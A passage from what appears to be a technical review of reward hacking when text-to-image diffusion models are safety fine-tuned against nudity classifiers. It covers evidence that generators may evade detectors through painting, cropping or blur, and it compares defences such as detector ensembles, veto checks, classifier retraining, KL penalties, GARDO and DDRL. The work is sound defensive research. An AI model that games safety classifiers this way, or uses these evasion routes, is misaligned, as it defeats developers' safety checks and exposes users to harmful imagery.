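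| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% | 11.6 points |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 14.4 points |

The gap is about as large for violence, hate and illegal activity as for sexual prompts. If the variant were hiding nudity, the gap should be largest for sexual prompts. The wording of the phrases most likely explains this. The safe phrases that the variant drops describe non-violent images without gore or weapons, while the remaining unsafe phrases mention only sex and nudity. The variant's training therefore did much less to discourage violent or disturbing pictures, which sexual prompts can also produce.

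Q16 is also an odd choice for detecting nudity. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that it compares the CLIP vector of the whole image with a fixed set of stored vectors, so it doesn't look for body parts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Q16 only for harms other than nudity, because its stored prompts cover inappropriate content in general, and warns that evaluators can disagree because they use different severity thresholds. Q16 also did very badly on sexual images in Xu and colleagues' tests.

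Distorted bodies might also set off Q16, though the limited evidence is against this. A model that appears to be the same variant had an FID of 48.50 on ordinary captions, compared with 52.28 for the main model, so its images were no more distorted by that measure. Kumar and colleagues don't report FID on harmful prompts, so distortion there remains possible.

The main model's Q16 score may also make it look safer than it is, because its reward and Q16 both rely on versions of CLIP. Training that moves images towards "appropriate image" in one version could lower their Q16 score without an equal change in what people see. In that case, the variant's score would be the more accurate one.

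Detectors often disagree widely even when the generator has had no safety training. *TEA* (2026) used two detectors to score the same pictures from an unmodified generator, FLUX.1-dev. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent of the pictures, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language guard model, flagged 11.5 percent.

People could settle the question for Kumar and colleagues' variant by looking at the images. I2P has 931 sexual prompts, so 27.18 percent is about 253 images. NudeNet made only 15 detections across the whole test, so if both detectors scored the same pictures, at least 238 of those 253 images had no NudeNet detection. One person could check them in an afternoon, but the paper doesn't report that anyone did.

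### Has anyone looked at the images that pass?

A limited literature search found no study that trained a generator on a safety classifier's reward and then had people rate the images that passed the classifier. Such a study would show evasion most directly.

Han and colleagues attacked ShieldDiff with SneakyPrompt, a program that rewrites prompts to get past safety measures, and the nudity detector NudeNet flagged 3.3 percent of the resulting images. The researchers inspected the flagged images and found only false alarms. They don't report inspecting the 96.7 percent that NudeNet passed, which is where any disguised nudity would be. NudeNet was also part of the training reward, so it would probably miss any nudity that the model had learned to disguise during training.

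The proposed replacement for the CLIP score has the same weakness. It multiplies the CLIP score by one minus NudeNet's highest nudity score. A nude that NudeNet misses would score high because it matches the prompt and no detection lowers its score.

ShieldDiff includes some evidence against evasion, in the form of examples where its model produces safe pictures in several artistic forms, including paintings, sketches and sculptures. If training had only taught the model to avoid photographic nudity, it should still produce nude paintings. The paper shows only a few selected examples, but they are the only pictures in this literature that bear directly on whether a model trained with a NudeNet reward still produces stylized nudity.

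Han and Lee measured something closer to evasion. They trained a small network to stand in for NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, using pictures from the original generator, then tested it again on pictures made with the trained steering network. The share of unsafe cases the stand-in missed rose from 4 to 6 percent.

Training that exploited the network would produce a rise like this, but so would an ordinary loss of accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Han and Lee favor the second explanation and regard the change as small. The test also counts a miss only when the two original classifiers caught the harm, so any picture that fooled all three would count as safe. Han and Lee also scored their results with Q16, which had no role in the training, but Q16 has a poor record on sexual images, so its scores are limited evidence about nudity.

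The closest human study is in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on erasure. Five student annotators labeled 2,000 images from each of ten methods as nude or not nude, and their judgments agreed with the automatic evaluation that the paper's method greatly reduced nudity. This agreement is reassuring about detectors in general, but the paper describes its method as unlearning and gives no sign that it used a classifier's reward. Without a reward for getting past the detector, there is less reason to expect a generator to favor nude images that the detector misses.

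*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) used no classifier. People judged the safety of images generated from unsafe prompts, and training used their judgments directly. The fine-tuned model consistently produced safe images. Annotators who recognised a disguised nude would have judged it unsafe, so the result suggests that a generator can learn to be safer by human standards. It doesn't show what happens when a classifier gives the reward.

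Evasion by stylization or cropping is therefore suspected but not confirmed. The main reason to suspect stylization is that classifiers are known to have difficulty with painted images. A further hint is that Kumar and colleagues built their reward on HPSv2, and Clark and colleagues found that training on this model made pictures more colourful and less photographic. The FID of Kumar and colleagues' main model on ordinary captions rose from 37.35 to 52.28, which they attribute to training on generated images. A shift in style could also have contributed, and could have made nudity harder for NudeNet to detect, but nobody has tested this.

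The evidence for cropping is slightly better, since labelers at Black Forest Labs saw a safety-tuned model do it. But the company's training method is unknown, and a cropped picture may really be harmless. There is no evidence yet of a classifier-trained generator making cropped pictures that still look explicit to people.

Blur seems a less promising way to get past NudeNet. *VisualErase* (2026) found that censor-like blur and abstract, body-like textures can trigger NudeNet even when no explicit anatomy is recognisable, so a generator that blurred its nudes might still be penalised. The paper used a cut-off of 0.45, and a higher one would let more blurred images through.

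### Newer generators

Kumar and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues all trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. Han and Li did too, apart from a small test on the larger SDXL. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and current generators may not game rewards in the same way or as often.

Han and Lee have the most substantial results on a newer architecture. On Stable Diffusion 3.0, a flow-matching model from 2024, their steering network cut the share of flagged images from 44 to 23 percent on ordinary I2P prompts and from 52 to 19 percent on adversarial versions. FID rose from 13.97 to 16.31, which gives no sign that image quality collapsed. But a network that only steers a frozen generator has far less room than ordinary fine-tuning to learn ways of hiding unsafe content from the classifier.

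Detectors also behave differently on images from newer generators. *TEA* reports that after nudity was erased from FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet still flagged clothed people because their shoulders, midriffs or upper chests were visible. The paper suggests that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin make a body-part detector more likely to flag an image. In *VisualErase*, NudeNet counted 30.5 percent of one set of attacks as successful, while a stricter test found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of the images. The stricter test prioritised avoiding false alarms, so it may have missed some borderline cases.

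With false alarms on this scale, a NudeNet reward would penalise a realistic generator for bare shoulders as well as for nudity, and the generator could raise its reward by covering more skin or leaving people out. On newer models, the reward might produce more results like the empty swimsuits than like the disguised nudes that researchers worry about, though nobody appears to have tested this.

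## Designing a reward that is harder to satisfy falsely

Developers can make a safety reward harder to game by adding a reward for what the picture should show, combining several detectors, checking for known tricks, or updating the classifier during training. These changes guard against different outcomes, and researchers have tried most of them only on rewards for attractive or accurate pictures.

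### Rewarding what the picture should show

A reward for matching a description should discourage destruction, because a grey smear matches no scene. ForceForget combines a safety reward and an alignment reward with equal weights:

$$r = r_{\text{safe}} + r_{\text{align}}, \qquad r_{\text{safe}} = s_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,s_{\text{porn}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{neutral}}$ and $s_{\text{porn}}$ are the classifier's scores for its "Neutral" and "Porn" classes. Han and Li rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

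The alignment reward has two parts, both measured with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The first part compares the generated picture with a cleaned caption. A captioning model called BLIP describes the picture, and a filter deletes sexual words, so "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". The second part compares the picture with a fixed phrase, "a photo of person wearing cloth".

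Han and Li also trained with one reward at a time to see what each contributes. In the table, nudity removal is the share of images generated from I2P's 931 sexual prompts in which NudeNet found no exposed female breasts, genitals, buttocks or anus. The CLIP score comes from 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Epoch | Removal, safety reward only | CLIP score, safety reward only | Removal, alignment reward only | CLIP score, alignment reward only |
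|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76% | 31.05 | 91.94% | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.12% | 30.64 | 92.48% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70% | 30.26 | 93.56% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24% | 21.16 | 93.45% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13% | 29.84 | 93.89% | 31.01 |

With the safety reward alone, the CLIP score fell from 31.05 to 29.84, so the model gradually got worse at following harmless prompts. The score of 21.16 at epoch 40 may be a misprint, because the scores on either side are 30.26 and 29.84, and a real collapse would have had to reverse itself within ten epochs.

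The removal figures look more impressive than they are because the original generator already scores above zero. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version used in this experiment, scored 78.3 percent on the same kind of prompts.

The alignment reward removed nearly as much nudity as the safety reward without using a safety classifier, probably because the fixed phrase directly rewards clothes. Han and Li write that the model has difficulty erasing nudity with the alignment reward alone, but at epoch 50 the two runs differed by only 2.2 points, or about 21 images.

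Training with both rewards for 60 epochs reached 97.96 percent removal, the best of any run, with a CLIP score of 30.79 on a larger set of captions. Doubling the weight on the safety reward cut removal to 81.95 percent, far below what the safety reward achieved alone. The most likely reason is that results vary a lot between runs, so small differences between these settings mean little.

The cleaned caption offers limited protection for the requested scene because BLIP describes whatever the generator draws. If the generator switched to bowls of fruit, the caption would mention fruit and the picture would match it well. Han and Li added the fixed phrase to stop the model from drifting towards arbitrary content late in training.

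The fixed phrase suits training prompts such as "nudity", which describe no scene. For "a nude woman reading by a window", it would favour any clothed person, with or without the book and the window. A better target would be the prompt with its harmful words removed, "a woman reading by a window", which would discourage substitution as well as destruction. (Kumar and colleagues' steering reward does something similar by shifting the prompt's vector towards safe descriptions.)

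Neither version reliably prevents evasion. A painted or softly blurred nude with blond hair still matches "a woman with blond hair", because the filter has deleted the word that described the nudity. The fixed phrase should help somewhat, since a nude is a worse match for "wearing cloth" and a painting is a worse match for "photo". How much it helps depends on how strongly CLIP's score responds to those details in a disguised picture, which Han and Li don't measure.

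Their alignment reward also didn't fully protect image quality. They show that some harmless pictures came out degraded, and relate this to an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can push generators towards cartoons and illustrations. A drift towards cartoons could also make nudity harder for the classifier to detect.

### Combining detectors that fail differently

If one detector misses painted nudes, a developer can add another that catches them and base the penalty on the higher of the two scores rather than their average. Suppose both detectors give a photographic nude a harm score of 0.95, but a painted version gets 0.1 from one and 0.9 from the other. Averaging the painted version's scores gives 0.5, so the generator can nearly halve its penalty by making the nude a painting, even though one detector still catches it. The penalty barely drops if the developer uses the higher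 score, 0.9.

Taking the maximum of the detectors' scores is stricter than using Han and Lee's weighted average, but it also keeps every false alarm. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless pictures, and their errors were independent, the maximum would flag 19 percent of those pictures.

Multiplying the miss rates of combined detectors makes them look safer than they are. If their errors were independent, two detectors that each miss 20 percent of harmful images would both miss only 4 percent. But detectors trained mostly on photographs are likely to miss many of the same harmful paintings, and reward training favours the images that all the detectors miss. A developer should choose the second detector by testing it on harmful images that the first one passed.

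*ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses both NudeNet and Q16 to label generated images for a dataset. If the two were used as a reward, Q16 would add only a weak check against disguised nudity, because it does poorly on sexual images.

Some evidence suggests that requiring several classifiers to agree works better than using one. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) tried to keep stock-photo watermarks out of generated pictures of churches. They trained five small classifiers and multiplied their scores, so a low score from any one counted against a picture. People who checked the results found watermarks in 11.4 percent of the original generator's pictures, 3.02 percent of those made with one classifier and 1.36 percent of those made with all five.

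The five classifiers learned from the same 30 watermarked pictures and differed mainly in their clean examples, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. They also steered only a frozen generator, and fine-tuning a generator against them for thousands of steps would be a much harder test.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* ran that kind of test, though without a safety classifier. It trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of several rewards. These included HPS, which predicts which pictures people prefer, and an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.

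Training on HPS produced garish colours, and training on the object detector produced simple scenes centred on the object. Combining the two rewards made training steadier but left the colours oversaturated. Structural artifacts such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs appeared under every reward, including the combination.

The added reward against artifacts, called ArtifactReward, is computed by asking a vision-language model whether a picture contains any. Its value is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The researchers used a program to reword the question repeatedly, without retraining the model. The program used about 200 labeled images to find wordings that separated clean pictures from flawed ones.

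GPT-4o scored the realism of pictures from the two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Realism, smaller model | Realism, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Adding the object detector to HPS raised realism by 0.03 on the smaller model and 0.10 on the larger one. Adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.12 and 0.19. Once ArtifactReward was in place, the object detector made almost no difference to realism.

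A test on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had artifacts and one that didn't, suggests why. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 108, close to chance. ArtifactReward scored it higher in 161, though these pairs may overlap with the images used to word its question, in which case 161 is optimistic. So HPS and the object detector measure different things, but both often miss artifacts, and combining them doesn't fix this.

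Adding ArtifactReward to HPS improved realism but, on the smaller model, lowered the attractiveness score from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid. GPT-4o gave both scores, so the results also depend on how well its ratings match people's.

In safety training, ArtifactReward would mainly discourage the generator from destroying images. It would do little about a painted nude, because the reworded question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. A developer could use the same method to build a detector for disguised nudity from a few hundred images that passed the safety classifier and that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. This would be easy to try, but there is no published result.

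### Checks for known tricks

A more targeted approach is to find out how the generator games the reward and write a check for each exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this with FLUX.2-dev, a much newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4. The main reward predicts human preferences and was trained on about 5 million votes. Other rewards use checklists of yes-or-no questions about the picture.

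After a first training run, researchers examined 205 cases in which the model had done badly and found two recurring tricks. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it produced photographic pictures when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

The check for garbled text uses a vision-language model to assess a single picture. The check for style compares the picture with one from the frozen base model for the same prompt to determine which looks more photographic. The pair is judged in both orders because the judge may favour whichever picture comes first. The comparison is useful because a shift from the base model is easier to see than excessive photorealism in a single picture.

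Ban and colleagues use the checks as vetoes. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the batch average, the new reward is

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if a check finds a trick and 0 otherwise. An image with a reward of 1.2 drops to 0 if it fails a check, while an image at −0.5 stays there. Passing a check earns nothing.

The alternative to a veto is a bonus for passing. A judge model preferred the trained generator's pictures to the base model's 63.5 percent of the time with the veto and 52.6 percent with the bonus. When the main reward was PickScore, a public preference model, the figures were 57.1 percent with the veto and 41.9 percent with the bonus. Ban and colleagues argue that a bonus gives the generator something new to exploit. In safety training, a bonus for sharpness would reward a sharp nude, partly offsetting the penalty for nudity.

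It also matters which prompts a check applies to, because a photographic style, for example, is a fault only if the prompt asks for something else. Applying the checks to every prompt lowered the win rate from 63.5 to 55.9 percent, though it made almost no difference with PickScore. Fixed rewards have a similar problem in safety training. Han and Li acknowledge that their fixed reward treats all unsafe prompts alike, so it can erase too much on mild prompts and too little on severe ones.

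The checks did not improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2 percent in the first run, without them, and 63.5 percent with them. That difference is well within the margin of error. The run with checks did win more of its comparisons because of clean text. Ban and colleagues don't report how often each trick appeared before and after, which would matter most for safety training.

Similar checks could look for common ways of disguising harmful content. The following versions are a proposal, and no published experiment has tried them in safety training:

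| Change | Question about the new picture and the base model's picture | When to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Is the new picture blurrier or more obscured? | The prompt doesn't ask for blur, fog or censoring |
| Style | Does the new picture look less like a photograph? | The prompt asks for a photograph, or specifies no style and the base model produced one |
| Cropping | Does the new picture cut out the explicit part but still make the sexual act or injury obvious? | The prompt asks for the whole scene |

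The cropping question has to cover what remains visible, because a head-and-shoulders portrait can be a good answer to a prompt for a nude. The style question is less selective and would also penalise a clothed figure painted in oils. That seems acceptable if the prompt asked for a photograph, since the change of style is then a fault.

The veto would need a change to work with GRPO. Take the earlier group of seven photographic nudes and one painted nude, in which the painted nude gets an advantage of +2.65. If the veto lowers its reward only to the average, it still scores higher than the other seven. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the smaller lead back into +2.65. (Ban and colleagues divide by the spread of a whole batch covering 48 prompts, so the problem is milder in their method.)

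Giving a vetoed image the lowest reward in its group would fix this. All eight images would tie, so the group would provide no training signal. If a clothed figure replaced one of the photographic nudes, it would get the full +2.65 and the painted nude would get −0.38.

These comparisons also need the base model's picture for each harmful prompt, and a developer cannot lawfully generate that picture for some content, such as child abuse material. Checking a single image avoids generating the comparison picture but can't show whether training changed the style. Some vision-language models might also refuse to compare explicit pictures.

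### Updating the classifier during training

Checks cover only the tricks a developer has already noticed. The developer can also retrain the classifier by pausing the generator's fine-tuning, having people judge a sample of images that the classifier passed, and adding the harmful ones to the classifier's training data. This is the most direct defence against evasion because the updated classifier should then penalise the disguises used in those images.

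No published work appears to have tested this exact procedure with a safety classifier and an image generator. The closest is *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which learns the reward from people's judgments during training. In each round, the generator makes a batch of pictures, and a person marks each one good or bad and picks the best. A small network learns to place the good pictures near the best one and the bad pictures further away. Each picture's reward is its closeness to the best one, and DDPO uses these rewards to update the generator.

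The network learns from every new batch, so the reward adjusts as the generator's output changes. If a disguised nude appears, the person can mark it bad in the same round. Hiranaka and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way on the single prompt "sexy". On 14 other risky prompts, the share of safe pictures rose from 57.5 to 87.0 percent.

The method needed about 500 human judgments, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 per task for an earlier method that trains directly on people's judgments. But the test pictures also started from noise, saved during training, that had led to good pictures. Some of the improvement may come from that noise, and anyone who downloaded the model could start from random noise instead.

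Yoon and colleagues retrained a classifier in rounds, again to steer a frozen generator. They wanted pictures of a fish, the tench, without the people who often hold it. Of the original pictures, 69 percent included a human face. In each round they generated pictures using the current classifier, had a person label them, and retrained the classifier on all the labels so far. Two or three rounds greatly reduced the share of pictures with faces.

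Finding bad pictures by hand takes many labels when they are rare. A person might have to label about 1,000 pictures to find 10 bad ones. The same problem applies to harmful images disguised to pass the classifier. If a fraction $E$ of the images that pass are harmful (the evasion rate), finding $k$ harmful ones takes about $k/E$ labels. Finding 30 takes about 86 labels at an evasion rate of 35 percent, but 3,000 at 1 percent.

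Retraining the classifier takes the least effort while disguised harmful images are still common. A second detector could pick out suspicious images for people to label first, but the developer should not use the detector reserved for the final test. Labeling more harmless images is a poor substitute for finding harmful ones. In the watermark experiment, a classifier trained on 30 watermarked and 150 clean pictures did slightly worse than classifiers trained on 30 of each.

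In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a full fine-tuning experiment with a changing reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward and compared its pictures with high-quality reference images. Whenever the generated pictures scored higher on average than the references, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to tell the two apart.

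The final PickScore was almost the same as with a frozen reward, 22.78 against 22.82, but human evaluators preferred the pictures' quality in 70 percent of comparisons. Models with nearly identical rewards can therefore produce pictures of quite different quality. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary training instead limited the score to 21.84.

This method automatically labels every generated picture as a bad example. A safety classifier trained that way would learn to treat harmless generated pictures as harmful, so people would still have to judge the images. The trigger could be useful, though, as a signal for the developer. If generated pictures start to score as safer than real photographs of clothed people, the developer should look at what the generator is producing.

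Retraining can also make a classifier forget. After learning about painted nudes, it might become worse at recognising photographic ones, and the generator could return to those. *HPSv3++* (2026) deals with this problem in a model of human preferences. It computes the weight change $g_{\text{new}}$ suggested by new data and the change $g_{\text{old}}$ suggested by old data. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

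$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{old}}.$$

A simpler precaution is to keep the old images in the training set, as Yoon and colleagues do. The set also needs harmless paintings, or the classifier may learn to label paintings in general as unsafe and so train the generator to avoid them.

The amount of labeling depends heavily on what the reward has to learn. *HPSv3++* used about 212,000 human-labeled pairs to update a model of general taste. Teaching a classifier to recognize one new disguise should take far fewer labels, but people have to look at harmful images to produce them, and must study some closely to see that they are harmful.

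*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes building a sufficiently robust reward model for human preferences as impractical because of the labeled data it would need. Its method smooths the reward model's output over small changes to the image and to the model's weights, without changing how the reward model is trained. This should help against pixel patterns that fool a classifier only in one exact form. It would probably do little against a painted nude, because a slightly altered version would fool the classifier too.

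## Limiting how far training can exploit the reward

Even a carefully designed reward will pass some harmful images, so developers also limit how far training can push the generator towards a high score. Researchers have tested these controls almost entirely on rewards for beauty, human preference, object placement and legible text, so we can only infer how well they would stop a generator from evading a safety classifier.

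### Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking or delay it?

*PRDP* (2024) gives an early example of training with a KL penalty. Its test used 45 animal names as prompts and a beauty reward that, like most safety classifiers, scores only the image. DDPO without a KL penalty ended up making similar pictures for every prompt, while PRDP's own method, which includes a penalty, kept the pictures matched to the prompts. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may explain only part of the result.

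A KL penalty also slows training, so after the same number of steps the penalised model has usually had less chance to exploit the reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) instead compared runs that had reached similar rewards. Runs with and without the penalty showed much the same hacking, such as missing backgrounds and repeated layouts. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes to appear, but they judged this by looking at the images and give no scores for the comparison.

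*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* compared runs at matched reward and found that a stronger penalty helped. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a target score, with three runs per setting. FID here measures distance from the base model's images, so a lower FID means less drift.

| Reward and target | KL weight β | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
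| Object placement, 0.95 | 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| Object placement, 0.95 | 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| Object placement, 0.95 | 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| Legible text, 0.96 | 2 | 219 | 0.128 |
| Legible text, 0.96 | 4 | 138 | 0.185 |
| Legible text, 0.96 | 5 | 137 | 0.192 |

On legible text, raising the weight from 2 to 5 cut drift by more than a third, so the higher weight probably did more than delay it. But nearly all of that reduction came by a weight of 4, and reaching the target took about twice as long as at 2. Runs with a weight of 4 for objects or 6 for text did not reliably reach the target. Even at the best settings, the fine-tuned models lost between a quarter and two fifths of the base model's diversity.

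The two findings are compatible if the penalty preserves some variety but doesn't stop the model from using the main shortcut. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) supports this reading. DDPO with a KL penalty scored 6.93 for beauty and 0.47 on ImageReward, a separate model of human preference. The paper's own method scored 7.11 and 1.11, so a high beauty score did not require such a low ImageReward score, and the penalty had not prevented the loss in ImageReward.

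Finding a good KL weight takes a lot of compute. Jena and colleagues found that SDXL made high-quality images with a weight of 10, whereas the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each setting they tried took 32 hours on H100 GPUs. A penalty that adapts during training might reduce this search. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) includes example images in which one such penalty led to fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

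### The penalty also protects harmful images

The KL penalty has a more basic problem in safety training. It penalises the model for moving away from the base model, but the base model's outputs for unsafe prompts are what the developer wants to change. The penalty therefore resists the removal of unsafe content. It can also favour disguising that content over removing it, as the earlier invented example shows.

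In that example, 80 percent of the base model's images were photographic nudes, 14 percent were disguised nudes and 6 percent were clothed figures. If a fine-tuned model makes only some of these kinds, in their original proportions, its KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = -\log(\text{share of the base model's output that it keeps}).$$

Keeping only the clothed figures gives $-\log 0.06$, or about 2.8. Keeping everything except the photographic nudes gives $-\log 0.20$, or about 1.6, although 70 percent of the remaining images are harmful. The penalty is $1.2\beta$ larger for full removal, but the reward is only about 0.14 higher, because the classifier already gives the disguised images fairly low scores. Of these two outcomes, full removal has the higher penalized reward only if $\beta$ is below about 0.11.

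A developer could apply the penalty only to ordinary prompts. This would help preserve harmless abilities without also preserving the base model's tendency to produce nudes. But nothing would then stop the generator from ruining its images for unsafe prompts, so those prompts would still need a reward for depicting the harmless part of the request. Neither version of the penalty distinguishes a disguised nude from a clothed figure.

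*Distribution-Based Regularization* proposes supplementing the KL penalty with a reward for images that are far from the fine-tuned model's other images and close to the base model's. At an object score of 0.95, this gave a diversity of 0.200, compared with 0.184 for the best result with KL alone, and training took 7 percent longer. The added reward has the same drawback as the KL penalty. The paper acknowledges that staying close to the base model also preserves its biases, so on an unsafe prompt the reward would favour images that resemble the base model's nudes.

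### Penalising only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. They argue that the other images do not need it, because a reward that ranks images correctly does no harm. To find the unreliable rewards, they compare the training reward $r$ with $K$ other reward models, $r_1$ to $r_K$:

$$U(x) = w(r(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(r_k(x)).$$

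Here $w$ is the share of the batch that an image outscores under a given reward. If an image outscores 90 percent of the batch under the training reward but an average of only 20 percent under the other rewards, $U$ is 0.7. GARDO penalises roughly the 10 percent of images with the highest $U$.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model, which starts as the base model, with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty does not hold back later progress. In addition, it gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

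He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on object placement and, separately, for 600 steps on legible text. They then scored the images with HPSv3, a human-preference model that they had not used in training.

| Training | Object score | HPSv3 | Text score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.92 | 8.32 |
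| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without the diversity change | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept HPSv3 slightly above the original model's score, but the object score reached only 0.81. This does not contradict Liang and colleagues, because the runs were compared after equal numbers of steps, and the penalised run might have hacked the reward if it had trained until its object score reached 0.94. GARDO is stronger evidence because it matched the unpenalised run's object score with a much higher HPSv3. Its HPSv3 on the object task was still lower than the original model's, so it did not prevent all of the damage.

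(None of the runs in the table divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, the step that can magnify tiny differences. Without a KL penalty, dropping that division raised HPSv3 by only about 0.2 on each task.)

A uniform penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn something it could rarely do before training. In a counting test, researchers trained models on pictures of one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1 percent of the time. Training raised this to 9 percent with a uniform KL penalty weighted at 0.04, 28 percent with no penalty and 38 percent with GARDO. A strong uniform penalty might likewise slow a generator's learning to answer unsafe prompts with clothed figures, if the base model rarely does so.

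GARDO's test for suspicious images could be useful in safety training if the other reward models were detectors with different weaknesses. A painted nude that only the training classifier passes would then get a high $U$, but the test would miss any disguise that fools all the detectors. A fixed limit of 10 percent of a batch would also be too low if disguised nudes made up 40 percent of it.

The KL penalty is a poor response once the test has found a disguised nude, though, because it pulls the generator towards a base model that mostly makes photographic nudes, or towards a recent copy that may already make disguised ones. Giving the image the lowest reward in its group would discourage it more directly. GARDO also requires running the extra reward models throughout training, which He and colleagues list as its main limitation.

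### Training on chosen images as well

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that the usual KL penalty is unreliable when developers need it most, because training computes it on the fine-tuned model's own noisy images. As these become unlike anything in the base model's training data, the base model's predictions for them become a poor guide. In one run with a penalty ten times the usual strength, the measured KL divergence levelled off, but noise textures later appeared in the videos.

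Their method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with ordinary diffusion training on a fixed set of images or videos. In simplified form, each update lowers

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \;-\; \hat{A}\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the noise $\epsilon$ that training added to an example $\tilde{x}$ from the fixed set. The second is the usual policy gradient. GARDO keeps the generator near a model, whereas DDRL keeps it near examples the developer has chosen.

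Ye and colleagues tested DDRL mostly on Cosmos2.5, a video generator, in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. They used two rewards and generated videos from text alone and from a starting image. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons between a DDRL video and one from FlowGRPO (which has a KL penalty), DanceGRPO (which does not) or the original model.

Voters preferred DDRL in all 24 matchups, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points. If the votes were divided evenly among the matchups, each would have about 400, so the smallest margins could be due to chance, but the consistent direction is convincing. In one setting, DanceGRPO had the higher reward, 0.715 against 0.604, but voters still favoured DDRL by 10.5 points, so by human judgment DanceGRPO was reward hacking.

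An image experiment is closer to safety fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using only images from the original model as the fixed set. DDRL had a text score of 0.823, below FlowGRPO's 0.845 and DanceGRPO's 0.846, but voters preferred its pictures to FlowGRPO's by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO's by 53.0. The other two methods tended to simplify the scene around large, central captions.

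DDRL doesn't need to keep the base model in memory, but it requires suitable examples, and its basic version roughly doubles the number of network evaluations. Another version nearly halves that total by computing the extra loss at only one random denoising step. This version scored slightly higher than the basic one on text-to-video (0.636 against 0.627) but lower on image-to-video (0.143 against 0.180).

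For safety training, everything depends on the fixed set. In theory, DDRL ends up with

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

which is the KL optimum with the base model replaced by the chosen data. If the set contains the base model's own answers to unsafe prompts, DDRL preserves the harm just as a KL penalty does. If it pairs those prompts with pictures of clothed people, disguised nudes have a probability of zero in the data, and no reward can raise zero. A real network would not reach that optimum exactly, but of the controls here this one has the best chance of preventing evasion.

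The developer should not build that set by running the training classifier over the base model's images. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the images that pass are harmful, so DDRL would train the generator directly on disguised harmful images. People need to check the examples, especially the paintings and close crops.

Ye and colleagues also suggest treating a rise of more than 10 percent in a model's error on the diffusion task as a warning sign that its outputs are mostly hacked. In safety training, a developer could measure this error on harmless images. This might reveal a generator that is ruining its pictures, but it could miss a model that learns to render its nudes as paintings without getting worse at harmless photographs.

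### Smoothing the reward

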